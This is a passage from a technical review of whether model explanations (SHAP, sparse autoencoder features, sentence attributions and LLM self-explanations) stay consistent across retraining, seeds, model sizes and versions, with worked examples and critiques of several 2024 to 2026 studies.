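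Correlations were also lower on datasets with many features, which the paper attributes to interactions that only trees can use. A large number of unimportant features could produce the same pattern, for instance on CNAE-9, a text dataset with 856 features and one of the highest rates of disagreement (61.4%).

### Does the theorem hold?

Thackshanaramana also offers a proof that the gap between classes is unavoidable if the process that generated the data contains at least one interaction. An interaction means that the effect of one feature depends on another, as when experience raises income more for people with a degree. Under this condition, prediction-equivalent trees agree with each other more than they agree with linear models, and the difference does not vanish with more data.

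The proof has four steps:

1. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average, so it cannot reflect an interaction.
2. In a tree that has learned an interaction, a feature's SHAP value also depends on the other feature.
3. As the data grows, two trees with the same labels come to have the same SHAP values, so their correlation approaches 1.
4. The correlation between a tree and a linear model stays below 1 by an amount that depends on the strength of the interaction.

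The third step relies on the labels being equal, but SHAP explains a function, and equal labels do not mean equal functions. A small example shows the problem. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. Two trees give these scores and answer yes when the score is positive:

| a | b | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
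| 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Both trees answer yes only when a and b are both 1, so their labels match on every possible input, and more data would not reveal a difference in labels. But for the input (1, 1), the SHAP values of the scores are 2.125 for a and 1.625 for b in tree 1, and these values are swapped in tree 2. Equal labels are therefore not enough for the third step if SHAP explains scores.

SHAP could instead explain the labels, coded as 0 and 1. The two trees are then the same function, so both features get 3/8 in each, as the third step requires. But a linear classifier that answers yes when a + b is above 1.5 gives the same labels, so its features also get 3/8 each. The rule "both must be 1" is an interaction, yet the explanations of the tree and the linear model agree perfectly, which contradicts the fourth step. The written proof of the third step doesn't depend on the models being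 trees. The theorem therefore needs SHAP to explain labels in the third step but scores in the fourth.

One could repair it by assuming that, with enough data, all tree models learn the same correct score function and linear models cannot. Trees would then agree with each other because their scores are equal, not because of prediction equivalence. This would still leave open how much trees should agree on a dataset of ordinary size, where the measured average agreement was 0.68.

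The paper's claim that the gap disappears whenever there are no interactions is also wrong. Suppose risk is high for both very low and very high blood pressure, and no other feature changes this. A tree can give blood pressure a positive attribution at both extremes, while a linear model must give it opposite signs. The paper also suggests, when it calls its assumption mild, that correlated features imply an interaction, which is not true. The measurements don't depend on the theorem, and they are enough to justify expecting a large change in explanations when an update switches model class.

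### SAE features under a new seed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an explainer that is itself a trained network. It learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active units, and each unit contributes one direction, called a feature, that researchers then try to label. Training a second SAE on the same model reruns only the explainer, so any change in the features does not reflect a change in the model.

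Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that this noise can be very large. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed, and counted a feature as shared only if both its encoder and decoder directions matched. About 30% of features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M. The larger model also had the larger SAE, and on Pythia itself a larger SAE lowered the overlap, so these results don't show that larger models have less stable features.

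Training more SAEs reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in one still had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features had convincing labels, so a good label doesn't show that a feature will reappear in another SAE. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted where it would activate with a score of 0.865 out of 1, but its assigned partner in the second SAE was almost unrelated.

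In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to features that some SAEs learn and others don't. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The average reappearance rate was 75%, much higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, but they used a looser matching rule that required only one close decoder direction.

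The unstable features had little effect individually. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable features and of unstable ones. They made the unstable sets four times as large because unstable features are active less often, but removing them still did much less harm to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token prediction. The unstable features' labels tended to describe word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. However, the test averages over ordinary text, so a feature that is active on one token in 500 could matter a great deal for a rare behaviour and barely change the average.

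Individual unstable features did not reappear, but the space they occupied largely did. The main directions spanned by the unstable features of one SAE also accounted for most of the variation among those of another. Two SAEs can therefore cover much the same space with different individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 80 known features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

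The result is less clear in GPT-2 than in the artificial case, because the unstable features effectively spanned about 60% of the model's 768 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture much of the variation. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that the mechanism may not account for every unstable feature. The result still matters for comparing versions, since a feature may be missing from the new version's SAE only because the SAE divided the same space differently. With an overlap of 42% between seeds, 58% of features would be missing even if the model had not changed.

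### Averaging over several models

One remedy is to train several models and average their explanations. If each explanation is a common signal plus independent noise of equal size, and the explanations of two single models correlate at r, then two averages over n models correlate at nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r). Explanations from single German Credit models had a Pearson correlation of 0.28, so averages over 15 models should correlate at about 0.85. Black and colleagues found that agreement rose steadily with the number of models.

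Their selective ensembles also abstain when the vote is too close. With ten or more models per ensemble, no two ensembles gave conflicting labels on any test input. With 20 models, they abstained on 16.5% of German Credit applicants and on fewer than 4% of inputs in the other datasets. With five models, they abstained on every input, because even a unanimous vote of five has a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, above the threshold of 0.05.

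For models 1 and 2, the average attribution is (1.5, 1.5), which is right if the deployed system averages their scores. If the system uses model 1 alone, the average is still very repeatable, but it doesn't explain that model. Small ensembles may also do little to improve consistency. When Watson and colleagues combined three chest X-ray networks, the consistency score stayed at about 0.34.

Comparing several models can also show which explanations to distrust. Thackshanaramana averages the pairwise correlations for each input. When four models had an average above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. The thresholds came from the same datasets as these results, so a team would have to set its own.

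Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAE runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features.

### Constraining the training

Regularisation, which penalises large weights, narrows the range of models that training can produce. When a and b are nearly identical, any weights that add up to 3 fit the data about equally well, and a penalty on squared weights favours 1.5 for each. New training runs then tend to produce similar weights, and (1.5, 1.5) is a faithful explanation because the model uses both features equally. Unlike averaging explanations, the penalty changes the model itself.

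The penalty's effect is harder to judge with SAEs. Jedryszek and Crook's penalty left few features in use, and they suspect that much of the gain in sharing comes from having fewer features. Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller SAEs overlap more also suggests this. The comparison lacks a control, which would be an SAE of the smaller size trained without the penalty.

Jedryszek and Crook also report that adding a feature's direction during text generation shifted the output towards the feature's label in 13.0% of trials for the penalised SAE and 6.3% for the other. But they tested only features with a valid label, which excluded 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE and none from the other. Counting the excluded features as failures would lower the 13.0% to 8.0%.

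Feature stability also depends on the SAE's design. In the GPT-2 experiments, an older design that penalises total activation had only 0.3% unstable features, compared with 9.8% for one that keeps the 64 strongest units. But the older design explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% against 89%.

### Fixing the concepts in advance

A more radical option is to choose the units of explanation before training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, which their company, Guide Labs, built around a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts. Before producing an output, the model passes its internal state through a layer that represents these concepts. Each output score is an exact sum of contributions from the known concepts and a remainder. They report benchmark results within about 10% of the average for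 open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

If two training runs use the same library, concept 12 has the same label in both, so nobody has to match features by direction or deal with SAEs dividing up the same space differently. The runs may still rely on different concepts, since even Models 1 and 2 weight the same two fixed, fully labelled features differently. Two runs could also learn to detect a concept from different clues, or send different amounts of information through the remainder. To measure how much two runs differ, a developer could train the model twice with different seeds and compare the concept contributions on the same texts, along with the share of each output that comes from the remainder.

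## Do small and large models rely on the same inputs?

People who want to explain a large language model often study a small open model instead and hope that the explanation holds for both. Explaining the large model may cost too much, or its developer may offer it only through an API, which returns outputs but hides the network's internals.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They call the model one can study the surrogate and the model one wants to understand the target. They used eleven models from four families: four sizes of Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), four Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

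### Removing one sentence at a time

Their main test uses BoolQ, a dataset of short passages that each come with a true-or-false question. For each of 3,270 prompts, they recorded how strongly a model favoured "true" over "false". They then recorded this again with each sentence of the prompt individually removed, including the instructions and the question, for a total of 27,516 removals.

The log-odds ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) measure a model's preference for "true" over "false". A sentence's attribution is how much the log-odds fall when it is removed. If a model gives "true" a probability of 90% and "false" 10%, the log-odds are 2.2. If removing a sentence brings both to 50%, the log-odds drop to 0, so the sentence's attribution is 2.2. A negative attribution means the sentence supported "false".

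When a model's internals are open, one can split this attribution into parts. Just before the output, the model represents the prompt as a vector z. Each possible next token t has a vector uₜ of its own, and

log P(t) = z · uₜ − C

where C is the same for every token and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the equation for "false" from the one for "true" removes C:

ℓ = z · (u_true − u_false) = z · v

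The vector v is called the readout direction. A change in z affects the log-odds only so far as it points along v. If removing a sentence turns z into z′, and Δz = z − z′, then

attribution = Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

The length of v is constant within a model, so the attribution depends on the size of the perturbation, ‖Δz‖, and its alignment with the readout direction, cos(Δz, v). (The study adds up several spellings of each answer, in which case the formula is only approximate.)

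Suppose v is (1, 0) in two models, and removing a sentence gives a Δz of (3, 4) in one and (0, 5) in the other. Both perturbations have size 5, but the attribution is 3 in the first model and 0 in the second.

### Agreement on answers and on reasons

Chlenski and colleagues score agreement between two models by Pearson r², calculated over all prompts for predictions and over all removals for everything else. The medians were:

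| Compared between two models | All 55 pairs | 10 pairs of open models | Open pairs, passage sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions (log-odds) | 0.718 | 0.650 | – |
| Attributions | 0.451 | 0.399 | 0.394 |
| Average attention | – | 0.904 | – |
| Perturbation size | – | 0.843 | 0.599 |
| Alignment | – | 0.201 | 0.137 |

Models therefore agreed on answers more than on the sentences they relied on. Differences between reruns explain very little of why r² was only 0.451, since they would still allow about 0.91 for the noisiest pair. To estimate chance agreement, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same pair of model answers. The shuffled attributions still gave an r² of 0.175, mainly because removing the question weakens whatever answer a model gave. On passage sentences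 alone, the shuffle gave 0.017, compared with a real value of 0.404 over all pairs. So the models' reliance on sentences overlaps substantially, but far from completely. The study uses released models, so it can't show how much two retrainings of the same model would differ.

Much of the high agreement on perturbation size comes from the role and position of the sentences. Removing an instruction sentence changes z a lot in every model, and agreement only fell from 0.843 to 0.681 when sentences with the same role and position were shuffled. Attributions can agree better across models than alignment does. On passage sentences, agreement was 0.394 for attributions and 0.137 for alignment. One likely reason is that a cosine counts a tiny perturbation as much as a large one, while the attribution gives it little weight.

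Agreement also depends on how finely the input is divided. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered the median agreement for attributions from 0.451 to 0.168. The fall was just as large among the open models, which give identical results on every run, so noise can't explain it. Two models may rely on the same sentence but on different words in it.

### Attention agrees but explains little

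Attention weights control how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. People often read them as a sign of which tokens the model relies on. The weights, averaged over all layers, agreed very well between models, with an r² of at least 0.747 for every pair of open models.

Attention in one model explained almost none of the variation in another model's attributions, with a median r² of 0.002. This is partly because attention is never negative, while attributions can be positive or negative depending on which answer a sentence supports. Ignoring the signs of the attributions raised the figure to 0.20 over all sentences and about 0.14 on passage sentences. By contrast, perturbation size in one model explained 0.425 of the variation in how strongly passage sentences affected another model's answer. Someone who compared versions by attention alone would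 find them very consistent but learn almost nothing about which sentences support the answer.

### When the gap reverses

Two models' predictions can correlate strongly just because both models can tell "true" cases from "false" ones, which complicates the comparison between predictions and attributions. Suppose each model's log-odds average +3 when the correct answer is "true" and −3 when it is "false", and vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. Within each group, one model's confidence is unrelated to the other's, yet r² between their log-odds is 0.81 over both groups together.

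Attributions escape most of this inflation. Each one is a difference between two log-odds for the same prompt, so whatever the correct answer adds to both cancels out. Chlenski and colleagues therefore recalculated the medians within each group:

| Prompts | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
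| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap reverses in the last two rows, where the models agree on every answer. The prediction score there measures only whether they are more confident about the same prompts, so the reversal doesn't mean that they agree on reasons more than on answers. Leaving out the wrong answers also narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower r² for predictions.

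The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is therefore a poor measure of how often models are right for different reasons. The attribution score alone is more informative. Prediction agreement is still useful for choosing a surrogate, since pairs that ranked high on it nearly always ranked high on attributions too (rank correlation 0.94).

### Size, family and release

The smallest model, Qwen-0.5B, was the outlier. It agreed poorly with every other model on predictions, including the larger Qwens, and its log-odds for true and false statements overlapped heavily. We can learn little about a capable model from the attributions of one that can barely do the task. Yet Qwen-0.5B's attention still resembled that of the larger Qwens, which is another reason not to rely on attention. Between the 7B and 14B versions, agreement was 0.795 on predictions and 0.561 on attributions. Median agreement on attributions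 was only slightly higher within model families (0.489) than across them (0.439).

Llama 3.1-70B and 3.3-70B are successive releases of the same size, so they come closest to an ordinary version update. Their agreement was 0.956 on predictions and 0.826 on attributions, the highest of any pair on both measures. Rerunning each model gave almost identical results, so the remaining difference in attributions reflects the change of release.

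A hosted model can also change without a new name. Gemini gave identical attributions in five reruns, but they correlated at only 0.925 with those collected about two months earlier. The squared correlation, 0.86, is not far above the agreement between the two Llama releases. Chlenski and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the hosted service. Comparisons of explanations from a hosted model therefore need the date as well as the model's name.

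Models that agree under one kind of change also may not agree under another. On a dataset of inference questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed at 0.838 on predictions. But when Chlenski and colleagues replaced the system prompt with alternatives, the resulting shifts in the two models' log-odds were almost unrelated (an average r² of 0.095).

Models of one family can also look quite different under other explainers. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) compared smaller Llama-2 models with the 70B version by the Jaccard overlap of their most influential words. The overlap was low on both tasks, with both LIME and SHAP, and for every length of word list. Three runs of the comparison gave almost the same scores, which the paper takes as evidence that the difference is real. But an average over many texts can be stable even if LIME picks somewhat different words for each text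 on every run, so the repeated runs don't show how much LIME's word choices vary on the same model. The overlap was higher with SHAP than with LIME, which would fit with LIME being noisier.

### Mistakes that larger models correct

A larger model may correct a smaller one's mistake by using a part of the input that the smaller one neglected. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the three smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected failures on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and located the first wrong token in each. They kept only the failures where replacing that token corrected the answer, about 55 of 265.

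The method explains why the model preferred the wrong token to the right one. It starts from the difference between the two tokens' scores and passes it back through the network, using rules that divide each layer's output among its inputs. Each input token gets a relevance score, positive if that input favoured the wrong token and negative if it favoured the right one. One prompt asked for a Shakespearean travel plan without commas, and the 0.6B model wrote a comma where "and" would have worked. The word "commas" in the instruction had no negative relevance in the 0.6B model but clearly negative relevance in the 4B model.

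Tan and colleagues then ran the larger models on the 0.6B model's failures. In the cases the larger models corrected, relevance shifted towards the right token in the instruction, the task description and the answer so far. Relevance was nearly identical at every size in the cases they still got wrong.

Tan and colleagues take the shift as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons, but the method itself partly produces the shift. Relevance scores are meant to divide up the difference between the two tokens, so when a larger model comes to prefer the right token, the total score should usually move the same way. The variant used here doesn't force the scores to add up exactly, but a shift in the total is still weak evidence. Relevance in the instruction went from non-negative in the 0.6B model to clearly negative in the larger ones, which is stronger evidence because it shows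 where the change happened.

The smallest model also got all of these cases wrong. Even a retrained 0.6B model would probably have corrected some of them, so part of the shift may be unrelated to size. Where the larger models also failed, they may have done so for the same reason as the small one, but averages over three long stretches of text could also hide differences between individual words.

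### Agreement with human annotations

Researchers can also test whether size matters by comparing each model's explanations with the words that people marked as important. An early study, *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024), does this for four sizes of the language model DeBERTaV3, from 22 to 304 million parameters, using LIME explanations of 100 examples per dataset. It measures plausibility as the overlap between the explanations and the words that human annotators highlighted. It also measures faithfulness using comprehensiveness, which is how far the probability of the predicted answer falls after removing the words that LIME ranks highest.

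| Dataset | Accuracy, smallest → largest | Comprehensiveness | Overlap with human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.878 → 0.902 | 0.785 → 0.823 | – |
| e-SNLI | 0.920 → 0.932 | 0.726 → 0.778 | 0.282 → 0.256 |
| CoS-e | 0.331 → 0.378 | 0.304 → 0.391 | 0.233 → 0.230 |

Comprehensiveness was highest for the largest model on all three datasets, but only the increase on CoS-e was large compared with the standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. A more confident model's probability can also fall further, which could raise the score without any improvement in the explanation. Heyen and colleagues also question the measure on MNLI and e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A pair that does neither often still does neither after words are removed, so even a faithful explanation would get a low score.

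They suggest that the flat overlap shows a mismatch between LIME's explanations and the models' actual processing, reasoning that the explanations should look more human as the models improve. But a larger model may improve by using words that people don't highlight, in which case a faithful explanation would not look more human.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, did a larger study on images, training or fine-tuning 11 ResNet, DenseNet and Vision Transformer models with 6.9 to 302.8 million parameters. They applied five explainers, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, and compared the heat maps with masks showing the infected area of a lung or the animal in a photo.

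One of the two scores, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels the mask covers. The other is the average of the share of positive attribution inside the mask and the share of negative attribution outside it. Each combination of two scores, five explainers, three datasets and three model families was tested for an effect of size, and 48 of the 90 tests found no significant difference. The largest model came first in only 11 of the other 42, and most of the differences were small. By chance alone, the largest model would come first in a quarter of the ResNet tests, a third of the DenseNet tests and half of the Vision Transformer tests, so 11 of 42 is no sign of an advantage.

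The study has less power to detect an effect of size than its 90 tests suggest. A random ranking of pixels would have an expected relevance rank accuracy equal to the share of the image that the mask covers, and many of the models' scores were close to that:

| Dataset | Average share of image in mask | Relevance rank accuracy, all models and explainers |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.195 to 0.377 |
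| Pets | 0.297 | 0.293 to 0.458 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.014 | 0.009 to 0.033 |

If explanations barely beat chance at any model size, comparing them can reveal little about the effect of size. On the images of pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), most models reached an AUC above 0.8, although their heat maps hardly overlapped the marked areas. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may use cues outside those areas, but also point out that with such small targets, any localisation error can lower the score sharply.

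Overlap with a mask measures a heat map's plausibility, not its faithfulness, because the mask shows where an expert would look. The mask is a substitute for a true explanation of the model, which nobody has. The scores also don't measure consistency across models, since two models could each place 30% of their top pixels inside the mask and have no top pixels in common. So the result is evidence against the idea that larger image models give more plausible heat maps, but it doesn't show whether small and large models use the same parts of the image.

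### What a small model can say about a large one

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) tests the transfer of explanations more directly. It takes a LIME explanation made on one model and uses it to predict how another behaves, on computer science questions at high-school level. For Qwen 32B as the target, the accuracy was:

| Model that LIME explained | Accuracy in predicting Qwen 32B |
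|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 61.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 70.3% |
| Qwen 3B | 75.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 81.8% |
| Qwen 32B itself | 88.9% |
| Llama 8B | 71.9% |

The 0.5B model did poorly because the two models behave differently, not because the explanation was poor. LIME predicted the 0.5B model's own behaviour with 87.8% accuracy. From 7B upwards, using a larger surrogate in the same family barely improved the results. Model family mattered more here than on BoolQ, with Llama 8B doing worse than a Qwen model less than half its size.

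Averages like these also hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues looked for prompts on which Qwen-14B's most influential passage sentence predicts GPT-4o's well. They scored each prompt by the attribution of the sentence that most strongly supported Qwen's answer. In the third of prompts with the highest scores, the two models shared the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. In that top third, a sentence picked at random would match GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time, so some of the agreement comes from easy cases.

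Support is useful because computing it does not require access to the target. It gave similar results for the other five hosted models and with Llama 3.1-8B as the surrogate. Qwen's confidence did not work as a substitute, since the prompts where it was most confident had no higher rate of matching sentences for any of the six targets. This may be because a model can be confident in an answer that no single sentence supports.

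The method works much better for "true" answers than for "false" ones. A passage usually states a true claim in one sentence, but a claim may be false because of what the passage leaves out, and removing sentences can't reveal that. The method also does poorly when the target is wrong and Qwen is right, which is when an auditor would need it most. In those cases, their top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time even in the high-support third, compared with 66% to 80% when both gave the same wrong answer. So a small model can help explain a large model's mistakes mainly when it makes the same ones.

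For a single decision, then, it is best to treat a small model's attributions as a guess about the large model's. The guess is fairly good if both models do the task well, give the same answer and base it on one clear passage. One can test it first by computing both models' attributions on a sample of the prompts in question. If the API returns log-probabilities, this takes one call for each full prompt and one for each sentence removed. It may then be simpler to explain the large model directly and use the small one only for tools that need access to its internals. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which return no log-probabilities, so their results can't show how well an open model's attributions would match those of either family.

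## Models' own written explanations across sizes and versions

Self-explanations are free text, so researchers can't compare them number by number as they can feature attributions. Comparing the wording is also unreliable. One version might say that a tenant can't leave in March because "the contract requires three months' notice", and the next that "January was too late to tell the landlord". These may be the same reason, even though they share almost no words, while "income mattered" and "income hardly mattered" mean opposite things despite their similar wording. Researchers therefore usually test each model's explanations against its behaviour and then compare the test scores.

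Such scores measure faithfulness, which has two meanings for written text. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) calls a text explanatorily faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer, and causally faithful if the answer depends on the text. Only text that comes before the answer can be causally faithful.

### Inserting a word

The counterfactual test measures explanatory faithfulness in four steps:

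1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The tester inserts a random adjective or adverb into the question.
3. The model answers and explains the altered question without seeing the original.
4. The tester checks whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word.

If adding a word to the input changes a model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention that word. Siegel and colleagues give two examples from Qwen2.5-72B, which was asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one, a teacher tells her class to be quiet in a museum, and the second sentence says she wants them to enjoy the trip. The model chose "neither", but switched to "contradicts" when "enjoy" was changed to "exultantly enjoy", and its explanation mentioned "exultantly". In the other, a man sweeps the ground while someone enters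 a building, and the second sentence says the man is outdoors. The model gave "neither" a probability of 99.8%. When the building was described as "greyish", the model gave "follows" a probability of 93.8%, but explained only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

The original score was the share of words that changed the answer and were also mentioned in the explanations, out of all words that changed the answer. A model could get a perfect score by copying the whole question into every explanation.

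### Scoring mentions with a 2 by 2 table

The phi-CCT (phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test) avoids this problem by also counting mentions of words that changed nothing. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 insertions and 50 of them change the answer. A hypothetical model that writes short explanations might give these results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
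| **Word changed the answer** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Word didn't change it** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

The score is the correlation between the two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (20 × 855 − 30 × 95) ÷ √(50 × 950 × 115 × 885) = 14,250 ÷ 69,529 = 0.20

A score of 1 means the explanations mention exactly the words that changed the answer, and a score of 0 means that whether they mention a word is unrelated to its effect on the answer.

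Suppose the same model writes long explanations, which mention 40 of the 50 words that mattered and 475 of the 950 that didn't. The original score doubles from 0.40 to 0.80, but phi falls to 0.13. The difference between the two mention rates is 30 percentage points for both the short explanations (40% against 10%) and the long ones (80% against 50%). Phi falls because words that matter are rare, so most of the extra mentions are of words that don't. If half of the insertions changed the answer, phi would be 0.35 for the short explanations and 0.31 for the long ones. In real tests, words that matter can be even rarer. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer, and the model scored higher when Siegel and colleagues asked it to be concise.

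Their second new score, F-AUROC, doesn't depend on how rare the important words are. The tester asks for explanations of several lengths and plots how often they mention words that mattered against how often they mention words that didn't. The score is the area under this curve, from 0.5 (uninformative) to 1. The short and the long explanations above would each score 0.65 alone. A model that can write both on request would score 0.71, because it can trade brevity for completeness.

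Siegel and colleagues also define how far a model can game a score as the highest score it can get when whether it mentions a word is statistically unrelated to that word's effect. This value is 1 for the original test, 0 for the phi-CCT and 0.5 for F-AUROC, where 0.5 is the minimum score. But a jumbled list of the influential adjectives would still score well on all three. The tests also check only for the word itself or another form of it, so they miss synonyms and count "greyish is irrelevant here" as a mention.

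### The 75-model study

Siegel and colleagues ran these tests on 75 models from 13 families, 34 of them pretrained only and 41 also trained to follow instructions. They used three datasets of commonsense questions and made 20,000 insertions in each. Larger models were more faithful within each family. Every score rose with accuracy on the task, and F-AUROC was the most strongly associated with it. Instruction training made no clear difference, since models with it did better on one dataset and worse on another.

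The trend does not necessarily mean that larger models have more insight into how they reach their answers. On a commonsense question, an accurate model has probably used the same reason a person would give. If it has also learned to write explanations that people find plausible, its explanations will often be right even without such insight. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest testing it on ambiguous tasks with several plausible routes to an answer. Their results provide little evidence about cases where a model has a reason to hide how it reached its answer.

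### Predicting the model's answers

The simulatability test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model answers that a 45-year-old patient has no heart disease. A second model, the predictor, is given this answer and guesses the first model's answer for a patient who is 65 but otherwise identical. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation is that the patient's age lowers the risk, the predictor has a reason to expect a different answer.

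Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Most pairs came from real tables of data and differed in one or two features. Five models served as predictors. The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

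For Qwen 3 32B, average accuracy rose from 71.18% to 81.44%. That is 10.26 of the 28.82 points still available, so the gain is 35.6%. Across all 18 models the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%:

| Family | Models, smallest or cheapest first | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 11.0, 15.8, 24.2, 29.2, 33.9, 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 17.5, 36.5, 33.7, 34.9 |
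| GPT-5 | nano, mini, 5.2 | 32.8, 34.3, 34.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 26.8, 33.8, 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 | Flash, Pro | 30.8, 28.4 |

The gain rose with each increase in size in Qwen 3, but a Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters had the highest gain. The proprietary models showed no clear trend. Most of these figures have a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so the order of the top models means little.

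A model whose explanations are good on average can also give bad ones. Between 5% and 15% of each model's explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 let four men die and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it would not take active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve. On dilemmas of this kind, Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4%, meaning its answers were easier to predict without its explanations.

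### Asking a model to change its own answer

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested whether ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models could edit a text to change their own classification of it. Each model classified a text, for example as a positive or negative film review, rewrote it as little as possible so that its answer would change, and then classified the new version. The faithfulness score is the share of texts for which the answer did change. The models were tested on film reviews and on yes-or-no questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

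In a regression that controlled for task, family and prompt, each doubling of model size went with an increase of 11.9 percentage points in this score (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7). That average conceals a steep rise followed by very little change, which becomes visible when one averages the results over the three prompts:

| Task | Llama 3: 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B | Qwen 2.5: 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B |
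|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4%, 46%, 90%, 89% | 12%, 26%, 74%, 80%, 89%, 87% |
| Sentence pairs | 20%, 23%, 63%, 88% | 51%, 64%, 84%, 87%, 94%, 94% |

Doubling the size of a 32B model won't necessarily add another 12 points. The Llama models also come from two releases, 3.2 for the smaller two and 3.1 for the larger two, so other differences between the releases could explain part of the rise.

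A high score doesn't require much self-knowledge. Any competent writer can turn a negative review into a positive one, and a model that classifies reviews well will then change its answer. A useful control would be to test whether edits written by another model work as well. Low scores are also hard to interpret. A model that gives nearly every text the same label will almost never change its answer, while one that answers yes or no at random will change it half the time. The smallest Qwen's score on sentence pairs was close to that.

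### Why the size trends differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the range of models tested. The steady increases come mainly from families that include very small models, some of which can barely do the task. In Qwen 3, the gain rose by 13 points between 0.6B and 4B but by less than 2 between 14B and 32B. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves badly and that size stops mattering beyond a modest level of capability. The proprietary models they tested are probably all beyond that level. Siegel and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because they report a rank correlation between accuracy and faithfulness, which would stay high even if the improvements became tiny.

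The tests also require different skills. A model can pass the word-insertion test by naming one influential word, but its explanation helps a predictor only if it suggests how several features combine. The self-editing test requires the model to write well enough to change an answer.

Changing the prompt can reverse a trend among large models. Kalyvas and colleagues found that with a plain prompt, the film-review score rose from 92.0% for Qwen 32B to 94.0% for Qwen 72B, but when the model could still see its original answer in the conversation, the score fell from 93.5% to 84.9%. They also report that asking a model to list the important words before editing makes its edits look more human but less faithful. However, that prompt's faithfulness score, averaged over all models and both tasks, was 62.9%, which is lower than the 65.4% with the conversation visible but higher than the 61.8% for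 the plain prompt.

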